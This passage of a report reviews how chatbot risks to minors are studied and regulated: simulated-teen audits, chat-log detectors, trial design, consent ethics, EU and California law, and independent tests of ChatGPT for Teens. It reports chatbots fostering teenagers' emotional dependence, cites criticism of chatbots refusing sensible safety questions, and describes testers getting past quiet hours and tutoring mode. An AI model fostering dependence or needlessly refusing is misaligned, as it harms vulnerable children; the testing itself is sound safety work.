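### Testing the chatbot instead of the child

Researchers can test chatbots' behaviour directly, without recruiting children. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Common Sense Media (2025) described tests of leading chatbots and AI companions. The testers used accounts that appeared to belong to teenagers, raised subjects such as eating disorders and self-harm, and recorded the replies.

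Apps can also be tested with an AI model that simulates a child. KORA, a child-safety testing project, has a model hold four conversations with each app for each of 26 risks, or 104 conversations per app. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* covers 11 apps and reports that one went along with a simulated teenager's decision to skip sports practice to keep talking. Four conversations can show that a failure happens but not how often. An app that mishandled a risk in 20% of conversations would still have a 41% chance of handling all four correctly (0.8⁴).

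*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of these tests. Clinicians wrote 106 situations involving 13- to 17-year-olds. The researchers turned these into 983 versions by varying how much the teenager confides, whether they accept help, or whether they argue when the chatbot refuses something. One language model played the teenager for up to 20 exchanges, and another judged the chatbot's replies. The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, with and without an instruction saying that the user was a teenager and that the chatbot should avoid fostering dependence.

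The instruction, a few lines of text, reduced chatbots' failure rate on the emotional dependence test from 54% to 15%. However, most of the remaining replies only partly met the standard, and about 18% met it fully. A chatbot failed a situation if it failed any version of it, so the failure rate in single conversations would be lower.

The simulated teenager's behaviour also mattered. When the teenager turned down help from other people, the chatbot's failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the instruction and by 1.6 points with it. A test that sends one message and scores one reply would miss this effect.

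Using simulated children has an ethical advantage because no real child has to receive the bad replies, which is the reason *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) gives for using them. But simulated children may not talk like real ones. Clinicians found Mock and colleagues' simulated teenager mostly or very realistic, but no adolescents checked its messages. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) criticise other tests for using messages that sound like an adult trying to trick the software.

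They also object to counting every refusal as safe. In one test, a chatbot is supposed to refuse to say what happens if someone drinks too much at a party, although this is a sensible question for a fifteen-year-old to ask. Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people. These practitioners preferred replies that explained risks, asked about the situation and pointed to a trusted person. A child who found it hard to ask for help may not try again after a refusal.

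Other tests differ mainly in what they score. *CAREBench* (2026) tests how a chatbot replies to a vulnerable child and whether it refuses to help someone who wants to harm a child. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026) uses 368 prompts to test whether a chatbot encourages companionship or keeps some distance, though not specifically with children. *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* (Herlin) reports that models failed nearly half of KORA's scenarios on average. This figure depends on which scenarios the testers chose, so it doesn't show how often children's actual conversations go wrong.

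### Searching real conversations

Overreliance detectors apply the same approach to real chat logs. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were purely role play. They looked for 14 behaviours, such as treating the AI as a real companion, deferring to its judgement or saying there was no need to talk to anyone else. At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, and signs of harm appeared in 10.5%.

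The gap between those figures is a good reason not to treat the behaviours as harm. The most common behaviour was sharing details of one's private life, which is much of what people use a companion for. Five histories also contained about 61% of all the flagged messages. The first figure is therefore a poor measure of how many users have a serious problem.

The researchers then tested whether language models could find the behaviours automatically. The models did this satisfactorily for 12 of the 14, but failed on compulsively returning to the chatbot and on having no need to talk to others, probably because the first occurred only once and the second only five times. Those two are among the most worrying behaviours, since they suggest that a user can't stay away or is giving up on other people.

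The detectors would also raise more false alarms in real use. One message in five was a genuine example in the test sets, but messages showing emotional dependence made up only about 1.4% of what users wrote. Suppose a detector catches 90% of genuine examples and wrongly flags 5% of everything else:

Correct flags in the test = (0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

Correct flags in real use = (0.014 × 0.90) ÷ (0.014 × 0.90 + 0.986 × 0.05) ≈ 20%

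The same detector goes from being right four times in five to one time in five. That error rate might be acceptable if a flag only makes the chatbot suggest a break, but not if it triggers a message to the child's parents.

Audits, simulations and detectors all measure exposure, which means how often a child could meet a risky reply or how often a worrying exchange takes place. To get from there to harm takes two more numbers:

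Harm = how often the situation arises × how often the chatbot replies badly × how much worse off a bad reply leaves the child

Audits supply the middle number. They are like sending a fifteen-year-old into shops to try to buy cigarettes, which shows which shops break the rules but not how many teenagers smoke. Chat logs can help with the first number. Researchers have to follow children over time to get the last one.

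### A worked trial

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can steer 13- to 17-year-olds towards a sponsored game. Each teenager discusses five similar games with a chatbot and picks one to keep. Half get a neutral chatbot, and half get one that promotes the sponsored game. The researchers choose the sponsored game at random from the five, so about 20% of the neutral group should pick it. They want to be able to detect a rise to 25% in the other group.

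They also have to decide how often they are willing to be wrong. Testing at the 5% level means that, if promotion made no difference, one trial in twenty would still seem to find an effect. A power of 80% means that, if the effect is real, four trials in five would detect it. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

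n = 7.84 × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The trial therefore needs about 1,090 minors in each group, or 2,180 in all. If the true rates were 20% and 25%, roughly 218 teenagers in the neutral group and 273 in the other would choose the sponsored game. Even then, the estimated difference of 5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 8.5 points.

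The required number depends heavily on the size of the effect.

| Change to detect | Minors per group |
|---|---|
| 27% to 61%, as among adults in the bookshop | About 30 |
| 20% to 25% | About 1,090 |
| 20% to 22% | About 6,500 |
| 0.5% to 1%, such as a rare but serious harm | About 4,700 |

If promotion works on teenagers as strongly as it worked on adults, a study in one school could detect the effect. Detecting subtle steering or rare harms requires thousands of children, which is why the existing trials provide so little evidence about them.

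Several practical problems increase the number of participants a trial needs. If a month-long trial lost teenagers at the same rate as the OpenAI and MIT trial, which kept 981 of 2,539 people, it would have to recruit about 5,640 to end up with 2,180, though a single shopping session would lose far fewer. Assigning whole classes also raises the number needed, because classmates tend to like the same things. With classes of 25 and a slight correlation of 0.02 between classmates, each group would need about 1,610 people. Testing whether teenagers are more easily steered than adults would take four groups, with roughly 2,180 people in each to detect a 5-point difference between the two ages.

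### What would be ethical with minors?

Researchers could not ethically run a trial that gives lonely thirteen-year-olds a companion designed to make them dependent. The shopping trial is easier to defend because the teenagers spend none of their own money, every game is suitable for them, and the researchers afterwards explain the promotion and let anyone swap games. It still involves hiding something from children for an hour, so parents should know in advance.

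Randomised breaks are a good alternative for measuring dependence, because they remove a possible harm from children who already use a chatbot. But a break could harm some children. A boy who talks to a character every night because he has nobody else could have a bad week, as some Soulmate users did. Researchers should let children end the break whenever they like, check on them during it and make sure they know whom to contact for help. If a child ends the break early, that is also useful data.

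Staggered launches are a good way to measure the effects of new features. If a company plans to add memory to its chatbot for teenagers, it could switch the feature on in randomly chosen regions in March and in the rest in September. Researchers would then have six months to compare the two groups. Everyone who gets the feature would have got it anyway, but that is a weak defence if there is already good reason to think the feature harmful. The method works best for protective features, such as reminders to take a break, because the only drawback is that some children get them later. Companies already run randomised tests of new versions, though Meta's tests measured engagement rather than effects on sleep.

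Research with minors usually needs a parent's consent and the child's assent, or agreement to take part. Parent and child can disagree. The Chinese study of emotional abuse properly had guardians' written consent as well as the pupils' agreement, but a father who humiliates his son may well refuse consent for a survey about it. Cha and colleagues warn that requiring parental consent tends to exclude the young people at highest risk, and that children hold back when they can't count on confidentiality.

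Ethics committees in some countries can waive parental consent for low-risk surveys of older teenagers. A waiver seems reasonable for an anonymous questionnaire about chatbots, but it would be much harder to justify for a trial that changes what a child uses for a month. In either case, researchers should tell children beforehand what they will keep private and what they would have to report, such as a threat to someone's life.

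Companies hold much of the best evidence. Their records could show how many 14-year-olds are still chatting at 2 a.m., what a character said before a child bought a subscription, and how many parents asked for refunds. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants agreed to share their conversations, and OpenAI removed personal details before passing the conversations to MIT. The arrangement worked, but it covered adults and depended on the company's cooperation.

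Researchers can obtain chat logs without the company's help by asking users to donate them, but the resulting sample is selective. In the study that supplied Nguyen and colleagues with conversations, 167 of 303 adults agreed to donate theirs, and 37 of them sent only screenshots. People with the most embarrassing histories were presumably among those who declined. Nguyen and colleagues analysed the logs on their own computers so that no outside company received them, and reworded the quotations they published.

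Children's chat logs would need at least as much care as adults' logs. A twelve-year-old's chats may include things a friend told her in confidence, and the friend has not agreed to the research. A parent's consent to the research should not give the parent access to the conversations. The company could keep the logs, let independent researchers run their analyses on them, and release only totals for large groups of children.

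## What limits do companies and laws set, and do they hold?

Lawmakers and companies have set limits on chatbots without waiting for studies that can detect small harms, which may need thousands of children. European law bans some AI that exploits children, California has passed two laws on companion chatbots, and the makers of ChatGPT and Character.AI have restricted what minors can do. The laws deal with spending and dependence better than with changes in taste, and most of the strictest law does not apply until July 2027. When outside testers tried ChatGPT's limits for teenagers, some worked and several were easy to get round.

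### European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI that "exploits any of the vulnerabilities" of a person "due to their age". The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, somebody "significant harm". Regulators don't have to prove that the company intended this distortion, because the ban also covers systems that merely have that effect. According to the Act's preamble, the harm can build up over time. This matters for AI companions because a teenager might lose her friends after a year of pleas to stay, even if each plea is trivial by itself.

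Article 5's threshold of significant harm excludes smaller wrongs, such as a character selling its own soft toy to children who trust it. A change in a child's tastes counts only if it distorts the child's behaviour and significantly harms someone. Article 5 could therefore cover serious cases of dependence or overspending, but it is unclear how much lost sleep or money would count as significant harm.

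The advertising ban behind the TikTok audit in Germany comes from Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which forbids online platforms to show adverts "based on profiling" with a user's personal data when they are aware "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The ban missed promotional videos on TikTok, and it may not cover chatbots, because the Act defines online platforms as services that store their users' information and spread it to the public. An assistant used in private conversation does not obviously do that. An advert matched only to the current conversation also may not involve profiling. Article 28 also requires platforms open to minors to provide a high level of safety, and regulators might be able to use that duty against designs that encourage dependence.

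### American rules up to 2025

The main American privacy law for children, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, covers only those under 13. A service that is aimed at children of that age, or knows it has a user that young, needs a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. Under a revised rule that companies had to follow by April 2026, they need separate consent to share the information with other companies for purposes such as advertising. These rules make it harder to build a profile of a child, but they do not restrict what a chatbot may say to her. With a parent's consent, a talking toy bear could record that a five-year-old loves rabbits, then tell her about the toy rabbit in the same product line.

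The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and the maker of Grok, asking how they test their chatbots as companions, limit harm to minors and warn parents. It also asked how they make money from engagement, so the inquiry touches on both spending and dependence. But an inquiry of this kind only gathers information, and JCOTS mentioned no findings from it in August 2026.

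California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first state laws written specifically for companion chatbots. It covers AI that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). When companies know that a user is a minor, they must tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and try to prevent sexually explicit material. Only the break reminder is aimed at heavy use, and none of these duties concerns spending or tastes. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support before the law passed, because legislators had weakened it at the industry's request.

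### Adam's Law

In September 2026, California went much further with SB 1119. The state named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing any of the following with a minor:

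- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- claiming to have emotions, or to understand the child because of a special relationship
- "Encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support"
- praising the child out of all proportion
- asking for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship"

This closely matches the behaviours that researchers have found in companion apps. A character could no longer beg a thirteen-year-old to stay or tell her that it will be lonely. But the most effective tactic in the goodbye experiments, hinting at one more thing to say, is harder to classify, because a company could argue that it is ordinary conversation and doesn't discourage a break.

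The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. Chatbots may not use past conversations in new ones, though companies with effective safeguards can allow this for users aged 16 and over. Push notifications are off. A session can last up to one hour, and a child can spend up to two hours a day in total on one company's companion chatbots.

The memory rule may do little about dependence, because memory hardly affected how attached British adults became to a chatbot in the four-week trial. The daily limit would not affect most children, since the average user spends about an hour a day with AI, but it could greatly affect the heaviest users. It would allow a teenager 14 hours a week on any one company's chatbots, though she could switch to another company's app when her time ran out.

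The law bans adverts targeted with personal information from a child's chats, but it allows labelled adverts based on an interest the child has just expressed in a product. Its ban on improper advertising inside a conversation does not cover recommendations that the user explicitly requests. That exception is sensible when a girl wants ideas for Maya's present, but shoppers in the bookshop experiment had also asked for recommendations, and labels did little to protect them. If a company earns money from what it recommends, a child who asks for a recommendation may have little protection beyond a label.

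Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can also sue, but only for actual harm, and financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child. A family that pays $120 a year because a child became attached to a character could not sue over the money until it had paid for more than eight years. Prosecutors must therefore handle small financial losses spread over many families.

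On a plain reading, there will be six months in which neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law requires companies to remind minors to take a break. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors without giving the deletion a later date, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, as is normal for California laws. The new duties begin on 1 July 2027.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Tastes | Spending | Dependence |
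|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely | Only if significant harm is likely |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28 | In force | Through profiled adverts | Through profiled adverts | Possibly, through the safety duty |
| US children's privacy law | In force, under-13s only | No | Indirectly, through data | No |
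| California SB 243 | In force; rules for minors appear to end in January 2027 | No | No | Break reminders |
| California SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Signed; most duties start in July 2027 | No | Partly | Yes |

Other states have mostly copied SB 243. JCOTS counted 16 chatbot laws passed in 2026 by the end of July, typically requiring notices that the chatbot isn't human and plans for handling crises. The U.S. House had passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, but it had not become law. The bill would require break reminders after three hours and ban using minors' data for targeted advertising.

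### What the companies changed

Character.AI set the most drastic limit. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors. It first capped these chats at two hours a day, then removed them in November. Minors could still use its characters in more structured features, such as interactive stories.

It is unclear how this changed teenagers' behaviour. Some people who wrote about Character.AI on Reddit said that earlier restrictions had annoyed them into using it less, which is weak evidence that limits can work. But teenagers who lost their characters in November may also have moved to another app or claimed to be adults. Character.AI's user numbers could not show whether teenagers cut down on companion apps overall, because those numbers fall whether a teenager leaves to see friends or to use a rival app.

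OpenAI still lets teenagers use ChatGPT but has changed the product for them. On 18 August 2026, it began rolling out ChatGPT for Teens to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI's head of youth and families said it also shouldn't call itself a friend. The company promised more frequent break reminders, and parents and teenagers can set quiet hours when ChatGPT is unavailable.

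These rules depend on knowing who is a teenager. Age prediction means estimating from how an account is used whether its user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor can correct the error with a selfie. OpenAI says it applies the safer settings when it is unsure of someone's age.

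### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, was already testing ChatGPT with teenage accounts that summer, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half after. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

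ChatGPT's friend-like talk hardly changed after the launch. Testers sent 168 prompts about feelings and relationships from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most replies worked the same way as before. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me," both before and after the launch. It also agreed to talk all night, though it added a note about sleep. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the tester described a risk from another person, but rarely when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

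Some limits did hold. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit romantic and sexual role play, although it would answer as the user's partner when the user jealously asked whether it was cheating. It also ended fewer replies with a question, and in mental health conversations where experts thought a crisis referral was needed, the share that did so fell from 28% to 2%. This removes one way of keeping a conversation going, but many of the questions had checked whether the teenager was safe, and ChatGPT still often closed with an offer to keep helping.

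Testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch and saw two break reminders, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they spread nearly 400 prompts over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single chat, so a teenager who keeps opening new chats could talk all evening without seeing one. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot under SB 243, how the law's three-hour rule applies to it also depends on whether a series of short chats counts as one continuing interaction.

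Quiet hours blocked the app, but the tester got around them by changing the device's time zone. Parents can also choose study hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode that gives hints, but a pupil can leave this mode by deleting one word. Outside this mode, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, although a reminder to study properly appeared first in 91% of them. Before the launch, it had completed about 80% of assignments. The ease of leaving tutoring mode matters because, in the Turkish mathematics experiment, hints prevented most of the harm that ready-made answers did to pupils' learning.

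However, the testers were trying to get the homework done. A real pupil might sometimes follow the advice in the reminder, especially with a test coming up. The 80 runs show that ChatGPT lets pupils skip the tutoring, but they don't measure how many pupils do so.

The age-prediction results were the most worrying. Testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and used them as young teenagers would for seven days, sending about 1,000 prompts about lockers, middle-school homework and lifts from parents. They also told ChatGPT that they were 13. It repeated this age in its replies but never switched an account to the teenage version.

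OpenAI replied that a week is too short to be confident that someone is a teenager, according to 송 (2026), in *오픈AI 청소년용 챗GPT, 성적 역할극은 막았지만 부모 알림은 거의 울리지 않았다*, a Korean news report. How long an account has existed is one of the signals, so the software may do better with accounts that teenagers have used for months. But the reply fits poorly with the promise to choose safer settings when in doubt. A 13-year-old with an adult account could see adverts and lack teenage protections for that first week, and perhaps much longer.

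Testers found no adverts on free ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds, but the chatbot frequently recommended products with photos, prices and links to buy them. The institute does not suggest that anyone had paid for these recommendations.

### How far to trust the test

OpenAI disputed the institute's methods. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company's claim that most of the testing may have finished "before activation of parental controls was complete". This objection concerns alerts to parents. In a test of these alerts, the institute received none from more than a dozen new linked accounts on which testers had described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute replied that it had linked some accounts for longer and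 stood by its conclusion.

OpenAI may be partly right about the alerts, but its objection does not explain the friend-like talk, the missing break reminders or the adult accounts that never switched. A bigger problem for these comparisons, which the institute admits, is that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the test can't show which differences the new teenage settings caused. The institute also did not check how often its testers would give the same reply the same score.

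The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that industry partly funds the institute, including companies whose products it evaluates. ABC News names OpenAI as one of Common Sense Media's funders, and the two had also worked together on a proposed California ballot measure about chatbots earlier in 2026. If that money had influenced the rating, it would probably have been more favourable, but Common Sense Media also campaigns for stricter rules, which could have made the rating harsher. The assessment's prompts and quoted replies are useful because other researchers can try the same prompts.

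Child safety experts had asked for independent tests of this kind at the launch, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The next step would be to test whether teenagers who get the new version sleep more, chat less or do more of their own homework than those who don't. OpenAI introduced it gradually, which could have made this comparison possible.

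### Should the law restrict data or persuasion?

Privacy laws limit what companies can collect and keep about a child. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, argues in *AI and Platform Companies Are Building an Unaccountable Persuasion Pipeline* (2026) that these limits are no longer enough. A chatbot can guess from a few sentences what kind of child is typing, draw on what it has learned from millions of other people and immediately adjust its pitch. It may never store a record about her, so a right to see or delete her data would not help.

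This argument is strong because the persuasive bookshop chatbot steered shoppers in a single conversation. Privacy law is still useful, since a company with years of a girl's chats could presumably persuade her better than one with none.

The group wants companies to disclose what their systems are built to maximise. It would ban advertising aimed at children in chatbots, or at least personalised advertising, and stop companies from inferring children's emotions to sell to them. It also proposes judging companies by how their systems affect minors as a group, rather than by what the companies knew about one child.

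Disclosure would be the easiest of these to introduce, and it would reveal which products are trained for engagement, which experiments can't. Judging effects on a group also suits the evidence, because trials measure averages, whereas a family that sues has to show harm to its own child. But regulators would need large studies that nobody has done yet. They would also have to distinguish selling from good persuasion, such as talking a boy into practising the piano.

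American courts may limit all such rules. JCOTS notes an unresolved debate about whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies and whether users have a right to receive them. A rule about time limits or notifications might be easier to defend in court than one about flattery, because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot says.

### Safer features or an age limit?

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would ban minors from AI companions and require age checks. The advantage of a ban is that it's simple, since nobody has to decide how much praise is excessive and a company can't satisfy the law with a reminder that hardly ever appears. The case for a ban is strongest for companions that are made for adults but used by some children.

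JCOTS prefers rules on design. It recommends that chatbots flatter less and act less like people by default, remind all users to take a break every two hours, and make it easy to leave. It would apply such rules to assistants as well as companions, because people use both for company. It concedes there is little evidence yet that particular features cause harm across the population, but thinks waiting is also risky. It believes voluntary promises did little to fix social media and a lack of public data delayed action.

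A ban would also take away something useful from some children. Many American teenagers with depression get no treatment, and some of those on Reddit said a character had helped them when little else did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), because he feared its broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors. The bill would have kept children from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things, and no company can guarantee that a language model will never do so.

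In practice, the two approaches can have the same result. California's other new law of September 2026 requires social media companies either to keep under-16s off the platform or to remove features such as infinite scroll for them. Lecher reports a warning from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the law defines addictive features broadly enough to ban social media for that age group altogether. Adam's Law creates a similar incentive, because a company that excludes minors avoids most of the law's duties and mainly has to check ages. Small companies, which could include a start-up with a good reading tutor, may well decide that excluding minors is cheaper.

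Parental controls are a compromise that lets families decide. But few parents use or understand them, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, which draws on experience with social media. Adam's Law sensibly makes the protective settings the default, so children whose parents do nothing still get them.

Age checks are the weak point of every approach. Strict checks keep more children out, but they require adults to prove their age and may collect more data about everyone. Weak checks make a ban partly counterproductive, because a fifteen-year-old who lies about her age gets the version built for adults. Adam's Law lets companies avoid choosing between strict and weak checks by giving every user most of the protections meant for children. Many adults would dislike a two-hour limit, but few would object if characters stopped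 begging them to stay.
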